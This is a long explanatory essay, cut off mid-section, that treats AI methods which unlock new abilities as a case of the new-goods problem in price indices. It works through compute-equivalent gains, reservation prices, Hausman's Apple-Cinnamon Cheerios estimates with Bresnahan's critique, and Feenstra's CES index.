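# Valuing AI methods that enable new abilities: the new-goods problem in price indices as a model

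## Compute multipliers, price indices and the missing comparison

Researchers usually state progress in artificial intelligence (AI) methods as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computation an older method would need to match a newer one. A multiplier of 10 means that the newer method does the same job with a tenth of the computation. But if the newer method gives a model an ability that the older method cannot reach with any amount of computation, the multiplier has no finite value.

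Statisticians who compile price indices face a similar problem. An index compares this year's prices with last year's, but a product that first went on sale this year has no price for last year. Economists call this the new-goods problem. In economic theory, the remedy is to replace the missing price with a reservation price, the lowest price at which a buyer would have bought none of the product.

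### Training compute and the multiplier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 FLOP, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year.

If a developer trains the same kind of model several times, with more compute each time, and plots performance against compute, the points tend to follow a smooth curve. The measure of performance may be a test score or the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A better method moves the curve. Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, starts with the simplest case, in which a new method shifts the whole curve to the left by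 a constant factor. Every level of performance then requires that many times less compute.

Real curves need not move in parallel, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a function. It compares an older method A with a newer method A′, where "method" means everything about training except the amount of compute. The CEG function f is defined so that training with A at compute C gives the same performance as training with A′ at compute C/f(C). If f(10^21) is 5, a run of A with 10^21 FLOP performs as well as a run of A′ with 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

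When both methods follow power laws, the function has a simple form. Suppose that the loss above some common floor falls as k·C^(−α) under the old method and as m·C^(−β) under the new one. Setting the loss of the old method at C equal to the loss of the new method at C/f(C) gives

f(C) = (k/m)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is a constant, which is Ho's parallel shift. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with the budget. In both cases the gain is finite at every budget, because the two curves approach the same floor and the old method can reach any level above it with enough compute.

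Many researchers report a single number instead of a function. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide the compute of a baseline model by the compute of a more efficient model that performs equally well. They apply this to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, among other cases. The best earlier English-to-French translation model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A basic Transformer, which they treat as at least equal in performance, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, so they put the gain at 20 times or more.

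Gundlach and colleagues would call a figure like this a CEG multiplier, which is the value of f at one chosen budget or, equivalently, at one level of performance. It applies to other budgets only if f is constant, and f sometimes varies widely. When they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older network design, the gain was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one.

The multiplier also defines effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of current methods over a reference method. A run of 10^25 FLOP with a method ten times as efficient as the reference counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Forecasters like effective compute because it combines hardware and methods in one number, though that number depends on the reference method chosen.

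### How fast methods improve

Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50 times. He adds that he might guess differently on another day. The estimates he gathered from the literature leave out much of post-training (the training that follows a model's first, long phase of learning from text), and their error bars still run from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

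Most of these estimates come from one of two procedures. In the first, a researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draws a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but describes the procedure as quite unreliable because so few models qualify. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also relies on such lines, and the figure in its title depends on subjective weights given to the different levels.

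The second procedure fits one statistical model of capability, compute and date to many AI models at once. Ho and his co-authors did this in 2024 and found a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. They assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Gundlach and colleagues studied the same years experimentally, retraining old designs at small scale and extrapolating from the results. They could account for a gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year.

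Agreement between such figures is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, describes three well-known estimates that all imply a halving of compute every six to eight months. Two concern training and the third concerns running a finished model, and the post argues that the three have different explanations.

The spread in estimates of efficiency progress matters to people who use them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether automated AI research could keep accelerating without more hardware, and attributes 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result to the rate of efficiency progress alone. The evidence supports little more than saying that this rate is several times a year.

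The line-drawing procedure also cannot measure whatever made it possible to reach a capability level for the first time, and more data would not change that. It needs at least two models at the same level, and the first supplies only the starting point of the line. MIRI's phrase "catch-up" is apt because the slope describes how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after some model has it.

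### Where the multiplier fails

A method's plateau is the performance level it approaches but does not pass as its compute grows. A method is capability-unlocking, relative to an older one, if it reaches a level that the older method cannot reach with any amount of compute. The table gives an invented example in which the old method scores 60·(1 − 1/C) on a test and the new method scores 100·(1 − 1/C), where C is compute in units of 10^20 FLOP.

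| Score | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 55 | 12 | 2.22 | 5.4 |
| 59 | 60 | 2.44 | 24.6 |
| 60 | no amount | 2.5 | no finite value |
| 80 | no amount | 5 | no finite value |

The CEG function in this example, f(C) = 0.4·C + 0.6, is finite at every budget C that a user of the old method might choose, and it grows without limit as C grows. But if the comparison starts from a score of 60 or above instead of a budget, there is no C to put into the function, because the old method does not reach that score at any budget. Gundlach and colleagues note this case among the exceptions to their definition. They write that where a method plateaus, f may be undefined at some levels of performance, and they informally describe such a level as requiring "infinite" compute.

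The same pair of methods can have a finite ratio at one score and an infinite ratio at another. Suppose a laboratory used 12 units of compute on the old method and 5 on the new, for scores of 55 and 80. The new method needs 2.22 units to reach 55, so the ratio at that score is 12 divided by 2.22, or 5.4. The ratio at 80 is infinite, because the old method can't reach 80 with any amount of compute. A report that gave only the 5.4 would be correct, but it would omit the reason anyone adopted the new method, which is that it can reach 80.

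Effective compute stops working as a measure at the same point. If an analyst multiplies actual compute by the gain at the new method's level, runs of 3 and 5 units both have infinite effective compute, even though the first scores 67 and the second 80.

Whether real methods plateau in this way is an empirical question, but the choice of performance measure can determine the answer in advance. Gundlach and colleagues fit curves to their own experiments with the same floor for all of them, a loss of 1.9, because they treat the floor as a property of the text and not of the model. A common floor rules out an infinite multiplier, but scores on particular tasks need not share a limit. Their paper lists instruction fine-tuning, which trains a language model to carry out requests, among the "capability-enabling methods" that make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

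Tadepalli raises a related objection to single-number measures, about research labour rather than training. If one number could measure researchers' productivity, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks. In this model, neither can substitute for the other. A compute multiplier assumes what Tadepalli rejects, that enough of the worse input always equals the better one.

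### The good with no price last year

A cost-of-living index is the ratio of the spending needed in two periods to reach the same level of satisfaction. If a household needed 40,000 dollars last year and needs 41,000 this year to be as well off, the index is 1.025. Nobody can observe satisfaction directly, so statistical agencies have traditionally priced a fixed basket of goods. Hausman (2003) traces this practice back at least to early nineteenth-century England in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*.

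A hypothetical household buys bread and bus rides, and this year it can also buy mobile phone service for the first time. The figures are again invented, and prices are in dollars.

| | Price last year | Price this year | Bought last year | Bought this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread (loaves) | 2.00 | 2.20 | 100 | 90 |
| Bus rides | 4.00 | 3.80 | 50 | 40 |
| Phone service (months) | none | 10.00 | 0 | 12 |

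Last year's basket of 100 loaves and 50 rides cost 400 dollars then and costs 410 dollars now, so the price index is 1.025. The index leaves out phone service because the household bought none last year. It shows a small rise in the cost of living, even though the household gained something it wants.

Switching to this year's basket does not help, because the index then depends on a price for phone service that did not exist last year. The basket costs 470 dollars today. At last year's prices, the bread and rides cost 340 dollars, and the phone service adds twelve times whatever price the statistician assumes. An assumed price of 10 dollars gives an index of 1.02, 20 dollars gives 0.81, and 50 dollars gives 0.50.

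A matched-model index avoids the choice by comparing only products on sale in both periods. Phone service enters the index in its second year, and if its price has fallen from 10 dollars to 9 by then, the index includes that fall but never the change from no phone service to phone service at 10 dollars. The line-drawing estimates of progress in AI methods work the same way, comparing only levels of capability that were available in both periods.

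The omission can be large. Hausman reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did not add cellular telephones to the Consumer Price Index until 15 years after their introduction, and then made no adjustment for what consumers had gained. He estimates the gain at over $50 billion a year in 1994 and $111 billion in 1999. Hausman's position is disputed, and a National Research Council panel recommended in 2002 that the Bureau continue its practice.

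*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares ways of indexing the list prices that AI developers charge for access to their models. In a matched-model index, where a model counts only from its second priced month, prices per token (a short piece of text) fell by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7 per cent, between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that adjusts for capability fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.89 in logarithms. All of that decline came from the rising capability of the models on sale.

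Zhu's adjustment places old and new models on one scale of capability, so it treats a new model as more of something buyers could already get. It does not separately account for tasks that no earlier model could do at any price.

### The reservation price

Alfred Marshall had raised the new-goods problem by 1887, and the economist John Hicks proposed the remedy in 1940. A household that cannot buy phone service buys none, just like a household that could buy it but finds it too expensive. A statistician can therefore treat a good that is not on sale as if it were on sale at a price so high that the household wants none. The lowest such price is the reservation price, which some economists call the virtual price.

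Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2019), in *Experimental Economics and the New Goods Problem*, also find the reservation price for the period before the good existed, then use it to calculate an ordinary index. They keep Hicks's assumption that the household had the same tastes in the earlier period, when the good was unavailable. Economists never observe the reservation price, so they have to infer it from how demand responds to the prices people do face, or from experiments.

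No published work appears to have applied a reservation price to an AI training method. The closest studies measure other things. Zhu indexes list prices and stresses that the result does not measure what buyers gained. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, builds a trial price index for the services of AI capital, adjusted for capability, to track how AI spreads through the economy. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) uses choice experiments to estimate what new and free goods are worth to their users, but it covers goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras, not training methods.

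It is therefore an open question whether the economists' remedy, a reservation price, can give a finite value to a method whose multiplier is infinite. The multiplier is missing a fact about production, namely how much compute the old method would have needed. A reservation price instead measures what a buyer would have given up to have the ability. It cannot supply the missing quantity of compute, because no such quantity exists, but it might give the ability a finite value, in money or in compute that the buyer would have gone without.

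## How economists estimate the price at which demand for a new good is zero

Economists have to estimate the reservation price of a product that did not exist last year from this year's sales. They keep Hicks's assumption of unchanged tastes, estimate how much people buy at the different prices shops charge after the launch, and extend the resulting demand curve upwards until the quantity reaches zero. They then enter the price at that point in the index for the earlier period, with a quantity of zero.

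Hicks developed the idea in 1940 to measure national income under rationing. A household with a sugar ration buys less than it wants at the shop price, so the shop price understates what a little more sugar is worth to it. Hicks replaced the shop price with the higher price at which the household would have chosen to buy exactly its ration. He extended this method to new goods by treating them as having a ration of zero before they become available, in a passage quoted in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022). E. Rothbarth formalized the argument mathematically in 1941 and coined the term "virtual price" for the price Hicks had described.

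### From a demand curve to an index

Suppose that the household in the earlier example, which buys 12 months of phone service a year at 10 dollars a month, would buy 6 months at 15 dollars. A straight line through these two points reaches zero demand at 20 dollars, so the reservation price is 20 dollars, which is used as last year's price. With that price, the index based on this year's basket is 0.81, as before. The index based on last year's basket is 1.025 at any reservation price, because that basket contained no phone service. The geometric mean of the two, known as the Fisher index, is 0.91.

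The figure of 0.81 exaggerates the gain because it values all 12 months at 20 dollars, when the household would have paid that much only for the first. Averaging the two baskets roughly corrects for this. Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2017), in *The Digital Economy, New Products and Consumer Welfare*, derive a rule of thumb for another averaging formula, the Törnqvist index. If statisticians leave out a new good, the index is too high by about half the good's share of spending, multiplied by the proportion by which its inflation-adjusted reservation price exceeds its actual price. Leaving out products that disappear from the shops makes the index too low, and including them requires a reservation price for the later period.

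An exact calculation uses the expenditure function, which gives the smallest income that lets a buyer reach a given level of satisfaction at given prices. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, evaluates it twice:

y = e(p₁, …, pₙ₋₁, pₙ, u)

y* = e(p₁, …, pₙ₋₁, pₙ*, u)

Here p₁ to pₙ₋₁ are the prices of the existing goods, pₙ is the actual price of the new good, and pₙ* is its reservation price. The expenditure function is e, and u is the level of satisfaction the buyer reaches with the new good on sale. The buyer actually spends y, and would need to spend y* to be equally well off without the new good. The ratio y/y* is the cost-of-living index for the change from not having the good to having it, with other prices held constant. Hausman gives the inverse, y*/y.

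The expenditure function looks unobservable, but a demand curve contains the part of it that matters here. If the price of phone service rises by one cent, a household that buys 12 months needs 12 cents more to stay as well off. At a higher price it buys fewer months, so the next one-cent rise requires a little less than 12 cents. Adding up these amounts from the actual price to the reservation price gives

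y* − y = ∫ h(p, u) dp, from p = pₙ to p = pₙ*,

where h(p, u) is the quantity the household buys at price p when its income rises just enough to keep it at satisfaction u. Observed demand curves hold income fixed instead, and Hausman converts one kind into the other by solving a differential equation. The area under the observed curve and above the price is the consumer surplus, what buyers would have paid for the good beyond what they did pay. It is usually close to y* − y. Economists call y* − y the equivalent variation of the new good, although Hausman's later work labels it the compensating variation.

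For the household, the area is a triangle 10 dollars high and 12 months wide, or 60 dollars. If the adjustment for income is negligible, y* is 530 dollars and y/y* is 0.89. Bread and bus rides together rose in price by a little under 3 per cent over the year. Including that rise raises the index to about 0.91, in line with the Fisher index.

Hausman stresses that an economist needs only the demand curve for the new good, not demand curves for everything the household buys, provided that the usual assumptions about grouping goods hold. The expenditure function follows from that curve without further assumptions, so all the difficulty lies in estimating the curve.

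### The Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios study

Hausman tested the procedure on Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which seemed unlikely to offer buyers much that was new. General Mills launched it in 1989, when it already sold ordinary Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Cereal makers had introduced about 190 brands since 1980 and had withdrawn more than 95 of them. If buyers gained noticeably from one more kind of Cheerios, price indices that ignore new brands could be leaving out large gains to buyers.

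His data came from supermarket checkouts in seven metropolitan areas, including Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles. They cover 137 weeks, from January 1990 to August 1992, which makes 959 observations for each brand. Each observation records the pounds sold in a week and the average price per pound. Promotions and coupons changed prices a good deal, and economists need such changes to see how buyers respond to price.

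With more than a hundred brands on sale, Hausman could not estimate how the price of every brand affects the sales of every other. He split the decision into three levels. At the top, households decide how much cereal to buy. In the middle, they divide their spending among adult, child and family cereals, a division he took from the industry's own marketing analysts. At the bottom, they choose a brand within a segment. For the nine family cereals he used a standard model called the almost ideal demand system, in which

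sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ · log(Y/P) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · log pⱼ.

Here sᵢ is brand i's share of spending on family cereals, Y is total spending on them, P is a price index for the segment and pⱼ is the price of brand j. The coefficients gᵢⱼ measure how the price of brand j affects brand i's share. They are estimated from the data with few restrictions, so Honey-Nut Cheerios can turn out to be a closer substitute for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios than Corn Flakes are. The constant aᵢ also varies by city, and the estimated equations include a time trend and a measure of in-store displays.

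An ordinary regression on these data could underestimate how sensitive buyers are to price. If shops raise the price of a cereal when it becomes popular, high prices coincide with high sales. The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that moves with the price but is unrelated to shifts in demand. Hausman used prices in other cities as instruments. General Mills ships the same cereal nationwide, so a change in its costs affects the price in both Boston and Chicago. If the remaining price movements in Boston, such as those from a local promotion, are unrelated to those in Chicago, then the Chicago price reflects the shared cost and is independent of demand in Boston.

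The estimated own-price elasticity was about 2.2, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios cuts the quantity sold by about 2.2 per cent. Hausman then found the price at which the brand's predicted share falls to zero. His best estimate was $7.14 a pound, about twice the average price of $3.48, and estimates for individual cities ran from about $6.00 to $7.50. The standard error was $1.33, and the lower end of his approximate 95 per cent confidence interval was $4.75. That interval allows for sampling error in the coefficients but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

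The consumer surplus came to $32,268 a week in an average city, with a standard error of $3,384. For the whole United States it was about $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents per person.

To find the effect on the price index, Hausman multiplied the brand's 1.6 per cent share of cereal sales by the difference between its reservation price and its actual price, as a fraction of the actual price. The reservation price is about twice the actual price, so that fraction is about one, and he concluded that omitting this one brand makes the cereal index about 1.5 per cent too high. Brands launched within the previous ten years made up about a quarter of cereal consumption. If their reservation prices were also about twice their actual prices, the index would be some 25 per cent too high after a decade, an error of a little over 2 per cent a year. Hausman calls the assumptions behind this estimate "perhaps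 unrealistic".

The figure of 25 per cent also looks too large by his own method. It comes from valuing every pound sold at the reservation price, as does the 0.81 in the household example. When the reservation price is twice the actual price and the demand curve bows towards the origin, the surplus is at most half of what buyers spend on the good. A good with a quarter of the market would then produce an error of about 12 per cent at most. The rule of thumb from Diewert and colleagues gives the same figure. Over ten years that is still more than 1 per cent a year, which is large for a price index.

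Hausman adjusted his estimate for the new brand's effect on the prices of existing ones. A company with several brands can charge more for the old ones after launching a new one, because some customers who leave the old brands will switch to the new one instead of to a competitor. He calculated that General Mills would raise the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios by nearly 8 cents a pound and ordinary Cheerios by about 1 cent. This adjustment reduced the estimated annual gain to $66.8 million and the estimated error in the cereal index from 25 to 20 per cent.

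### Bresnahan's objections and Hausman's answers

In a comment published with Hausman's chapter, Timothy Bresnahan asked how a cereal that was surely a "me, too" product could be such a poor substitute for existing cereals. He thought that Hausman's demand equations imposed very little on the pattern of substitution where it mattered, and that their form did not produce the large surplus. His main objection concerned the prices in other cities.

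Prices in other cities are valid instruments only if nothing shifts demand for a brand in many cities at once. National advertising campaigns, fads and the gradual acceptance of a new brand all do this. Suppose a campaign makes Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios more popular everywhere and shops everywhere raise the price. The Chicago price is then high when demand in Boston is high, and this correlation with demand is the problem the instrument was meant to avoid. Bresnahan showed algebraically that the estimated own-price effect is then too close to zero. Buyers appear less sensitive to price than they are, so the estimated demand curve is too steep and the estimated surplus is too large.

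Hausman's second defence was that supermarkets may set prices before they know a given week's demand. Prices then could not respond to demand, and he would hardly need instruments. Bresnahan found this unlikely too, since a cereal company can tell retailers about a campaign in advance.

Details in Hausman's chapter strengthen the objection. He reports that launching a cereal brand costs $20 million to $40 million in advertising and promotion in the first year, and that successful brands usually receive similar support for another year or two. His data begin in January 1990, soon after the launch, so a national campaign was likely during the period he studied. The time trend in his equations could account for a steady rise in popularity, but not for a few weeks of heavy advertising.

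Bresnahan also rejected the deduction for higher prices on other Cheerios. Hausman had held the prices of Kellogg and other rivals fixed, but a new product usually makes rivals cut their prices. Even within General Mills, one effect raises the prices of the old brands and another lowers them, and with linear demand and two products the two effects cancel exactly. In 2003 Hausman moved closer to Bresnahan's view, describing lower prices for competing products as the usual outcome and higher prices on a firm's own brands as a partial offset.

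He conceded less about the instruments. The 1996 chapter notes that the same technique, applied to brands of beer, had produced elasticities of about 4 to 6, so the technique does not always make buyers look insensitive to price. This evidence is relevant but weak, because the size of the bias depends on how much national demand shifts in each market, and the bias could be small for beer and large for a cereal in its first years. In 2003 he acknowledged that identifying demand for similar products is a potential problem but maintained that checkout data from many cities solve it.

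He also made an argument that needs no instruments. A firm launches a product only if it expects the profit to cover the fixed cost of launching it. A profit-maximising firm that charges price p, sells quantity q and faces own-price elasticity η earns a margin of p/η on each unit, so its profit before fixed costs is pq/η. With a straight-line demand curve, the consumer surplus is pq/(2η), half of that profit. The expected gain to buyers should therefore be at least half the fixed cost of the launch. If buyers were extremely sensitive to price (a very large η), the margin would be too small for any firm to launch the product.

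The argument makes it hard to believe that new brands are worth nothing to buyers. But for a cereal that costs $20 million to $40 million to launch, it implies a minimum expected surplus of only $10 million to $20 million over the product's whole life, so it cannot support a figure of $78.1 million every year. This minimum is also an average over all launches, including the many that fail. Hausman notes that society may gain less than buyers and the firm do, because much of the firm's profit may come at the expense of its competitors.

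### Why the official index does not use reservation prices

In *New Goods and New Outlets* (2002), a chapter of the National Research Council report *At What Price?*, an expert panel considered whether the US Bureau of Labor Statistics should adopt the method. The panel accepted Hicks's theory and described how it would work in an index, but concluded that the Bureau should not include estimated price falls for new goods in the Consumer Price Index. As far as the panel knew, the Bureau had no plans to do so.

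The panel repeated Bresnahan's doubts about shifts in demand and added practical objections. To find the price at which demand is zero, an economist must extend the demand curve beyond the prices and quantities in the data, so the result depends more than ordinary demand estimates do on untestable assumptions about the curve's shape. A researcher can publish such an estimate with caveats, but an official index has to come out regularly, and other statisticians have to be able to reproduce it. The panel saw no generally accepted technique that met these requirements and did not expect one soon.

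If the Bureau used reservation prices, it would have to recalculate all earlier index values each time a new product entered the index, because the product would now have a reservation price in every earlier period. Adjusting an official index for new goods could also make it less relevant to people on low and middle incomes. Richer households probably value at least some new goods more than poorer ones do, and the index gives more weight to households that spend more.

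Several members of the panel would have objected even if the estimates had been reliable. Supporters of traditional price indices thought it "a perversion of the language" to describe the arrival of mobile phones or the birth control pill as a fall in the price level. They held that a price index should measure prices, not the cost of reaching a given standard of living. The panel recognised a drawback to this position, since the national accounts have no other place to record such improvements and so understate economic growth. It proposed that researchers develop a separate, experimental cost-of-living index instead.

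Hausman criticized the panel's study, pointing out that the Bureau had provided most of the funding and that the panel had largely accepted the Bureau's existing methods. He also thought the panel underestimated how much checkout data could help, since these data record quantities as well as prices almost as soon as people buy. Such data answer part of the panel's case by making estimates of elasticity at current prices more precise and easier to reproduce, but even a very large dataset contains no sales at prices that no shop has charged.

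### Half of spending divided by the elasticity

Hausman has a simpler method that relies less on the unseen part of the curve. It replaces the real demand curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the current price and quantity. The only quantity to estimate is the own-price elasticity, which is the slope multiplied by p/q, with the minus sign dropped:

η = −(dq/dp) · (p/q).

Each rise of one dollar therefore reduces the quantity by ηq/p. To bring the quantity from q to zero along the line, the price must rise by q divided by ηq/p, which is p/η. The reservation price on the straight line is

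p* = p + p/η = p(1 + 1/η).

The consumer surplus is the triangle with height p/η and width q:

surplus = ½ · (p/η) · q = pq/(2η).

Since pq is spending on the good, the surplus is half of spending divided by the elasticity. The household spends 120 dollars a year on phone service, and its elasticity at a price of 10 dollars is 1, so the surplus is 60 dollars, as before. With the same purchases but a different elasticity, the surplus would be as follows.

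| Own-price elasticity | Reservation price ($) | Consumer surplus ($ a year) | Fisher index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.00 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 20.00 | 60 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 15.00 | 30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 12.50 | 15 | 0.99 |

The straight line gives a lower bound if the true demand curve is convex, meaning that each further dollar on the price reduces purchases by less than the one before. Many products have demand curves of this shape, with a few devoted buyers who would keep buying at prices that put off everyone else. The true curve then lies above the straight line at every quantity below the current one, so the triangle leaves out part of the surplus. Diewert and Feenstra calculate that when the elasticity is the same at every price, the true surplus is always more than twice the triangle's area.

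If the curve bends the other way, the triangle may be too large. Suppose another company offers identical phone service at 12 dollars a month. Between 10 and 12 dollars, the household's purchases fall from 12 months to 9.6, and an economist who sees only this range will estimate an elasticity of 1 and a surplus of 60 dollars. But above 12 dollars, the household switches to the other company and buys nothing from the first. The true surplus is the area between 10 and 12 dollars, or 21.60 dollars. Hausman acknowledges that demand could have such a kink when a product competes with an equivalent one, but expects this to be unusual among new products because brand names set them apart.

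The bound also depends on an accurate estimate of the elasticity. In Bresnahan's account, the bias makes the estimated elasticity too small, which makes the estimated surplus too large because the two are inversely proportional. If the true elasticity for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios were 4.4 instead of 2.2, the formula would give a triangle twice the correct size. Assuming a straight demand curve avoids having to guess its shape at high prices, but doesn't correct an error in the slope at current prices.

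### The part of the curve without buyers

About half of Hausman's estimated surplus from Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios comes from the way his demand curve bends away from a straight line. Ordinary Cheerios sold 93,738 pounds a week in an average city at $2.64 a pound, and made up 21.6 per cent of spending on family cereals. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios made up 6.2 per cent, which implies weekly sales of about $71,000. With an elasticity of 2.17, a straight-line demand curve gives a surplus of about $16,000 a week, or $40 million a year for the whole country, compared with the $78.1 million that Hausman obtained from his full demand system.

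Hausman also fitted a constant-elasticity model to the same market. In that model demand never reaches zero at any price, but the area under the demand curve is finite. It gave a surplus of roughly $230 million a year, about three times that of his preferred model. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.13, so the two models imply similar responses to small price changes. Hausman rejected the larger figure because the constant-elasticity model treats all cereals as equally close substitutes, which contradicts common knowledge about brands such as Cheerios and Shredded Wheat. That is a good reason to prefer his model, but it concerns how buyers choose among brands at the prices they face and does not show what they would do at $7 a pound.

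Prices in the data varied by about 50 per cent and never reached $7.14, so no observation could have shown whether demand falls to zero there. His equation reaches a share of zero at some finite price because it is linear in the logarithm of price, and it would do so even if some households were willing to pay $20. Data from more weeks or cities would have made the estimated coefficients more precise but would not have solved this problem, because General Mills has no reason to charge a price at which nobody buys. Researchers can ask people about such prices in surveys and choice experiments, but they then observe statements or experimental choices instead of ordinary purchases.

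When a product differs little from existing ones, its buyers leave after a small price rise, so the reservation price is close to prices that shops have charged and economists need to extrapolate only a little. They must extrapolate furthest for products with no close substitute, and leaving these products out of an index is also the most serious omission. An AI method that enables a new ability is in this position whenever the older method is the only alternative.

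## Why an infinite reservation price can still give a finite value

The constant-elasticity model that Hausman rejected for breakfast cereal is called constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) demand. Households in this model buy at least a tiny amount of every good at any price, so the reservation price is infinite. Economists who use the model never have to work out a reservation price, so they don't need to use an infinite one as last year's price for a new good.

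The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. CES demand assumes the same σ for every pair of goods and at all prices. If a good takes only a small share of spending, its demand curve is close to

q = k · p^(−σ),

where q is the quantity, p is the price and k is a constant. When σ is 2, doubling the price cuts the quantity to a quarter, and doubling it again cuts the quantity to a sixteenth.

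### Adding up a curve that never ends

Suppose the household in the earlier example, which buys 12 months of phone service a year at 10 dollars a month, has a demand curve of this kind with σ equal to 2. Each year it would buy 3 months at 20 dollars a month, less than four days at 100 dollars, and about 50 minutes at 1,000 dollars.

Adding up the consumer surplus from the actual price p to some higher price P gives

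surplus up to P = pq/(σ − 1) · [1 − (p/P)^(σ−1)].

The table shows the household's surplus in dollars a year as P rises, for four values of σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes pq · log(P/p), where log is the natural logarithm.

| Highest price counted ($ a month) | σ = 5 | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 60 | 83 | 99 |
| 100 | 30 | 108 | 276 | 519 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 119 | 553 | 2,160 |
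| 10,000 | 30 | 120 | 829 | 7,349 |
| No limit | 30 | 120 | infinite | infinite |

When σ is above 1, purchases shrink faster than the price grows, and the total surplus approaches pq/(σ − 1). When σ is 1, the household spends 120 dollars on phone service whatever the price, so every doubling of the price adds another 83 dollars of surplus and the total has no limit.

A finite total can still depend heavily on prices that nobody has seen. Half of the surplus comes from prices above p · 2^(1/(σ−1)). For the household, that threshold is 11.90 dollars a month if σ is 5, 20 dollars if σ is 2, and 10,240 dollars if σ is 1.1. In the last case, the surplus is 1,200 dollars a year, and half of it depends on an assumption about how much phone service the household would buy at more than a thousand times the actual price.

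### Feenstra's formula

An economist cannot value several new goods by adding up their separate areas, because the new goods also substitute for one another. The trade economist Robert Feenstra solved this problem for CES demand in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices* (1994). In a lecture printed in *Celebrating the First Thirty Years*, edited by McCalla, Rossmiller and Bipes, he recalled that he chose CES because a price index is supposed to be a short cut to measuring what buyers gain, and having to solve for reservation prices defeats that purpose.

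His derivation starts from the smallest spending that gives a buyer one unit of satisfaction:

e = [Σᵢ bᵢ · pᵢ^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)).

Here pᵢ is the price of good i and bᵢ reflects how much buyers like it. When σ is above 1, the exponent 1 − σ is negative, so a good that is not yet on sale, whose price is treated as infinite, adds nothing to the sum.

Each good's share of spending equals its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. If a new good takes 10 per cent of spending, removing it leaves 90 per cent of the sum, and the cost of one unit of satisfaction rises by a factor of 0.9^(1/(1−σ)). Introducing the good therefore multiplies the cost by 0.9^(1/(σ−1)).

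In general, Feenstra's index is

(index over continuing goods) × (λ now / λ before)^(1/(σ−1)),

where λ is the share of a period's spending that goes to goods on sale in both periods. The index over continuing goods is a geometric mean of their price changes, with weights based on their spending shares. Sales records supply everything in the formula except σ.

The next table applies it to a new good that accounts for 10 per cent of spending, assuming no other good has disappeared. The last column shows how much extra income buyers would need, as a percentage of their spending, to be as well off without the good.

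| σ | Factor applied to the index | Extra income needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.988 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 11.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.810 | 23.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.349 | 187 |

If the prices of continuing goods rose by 3 per cent, the full index would be 1.003 with σ at 5 and 0.927 with σ at 2. The same sales records are therefore consistent with either stable living costs or a fall of 7 per cent, depending on σ. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. With σ at 1.01, buyers who spend a tenth of their income on a good would need nearly 38,000 times that income to make up for losing it.

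The formula also counts losses from goods that disappear. If goods that took 10 per cent of last year's spending are no longer sold, λ before is also 0.9, so the ratio is 1 and the index shows no gain from the change in the range of goods. This matters in markets such as breakfast cereal, where products come and go often.

Buyers' tastes need to stay constant only for goods counted as continuing. In *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition*, Feenstra (2009) notes that demand for a new import often grows for some years as buyers learn about it. A statistician can keep such a good out of the continuing set until demand settles, and in that case its growing sales lower λ. This partly answers Bresnahan's objection about the gradual acceptance of new brands, although shifts in demand can still distort the estimate of σ.

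### When σ is 1 or less

The satisfaction that a buyer gets from quantities q₁, q₂ and so on under CES demand is

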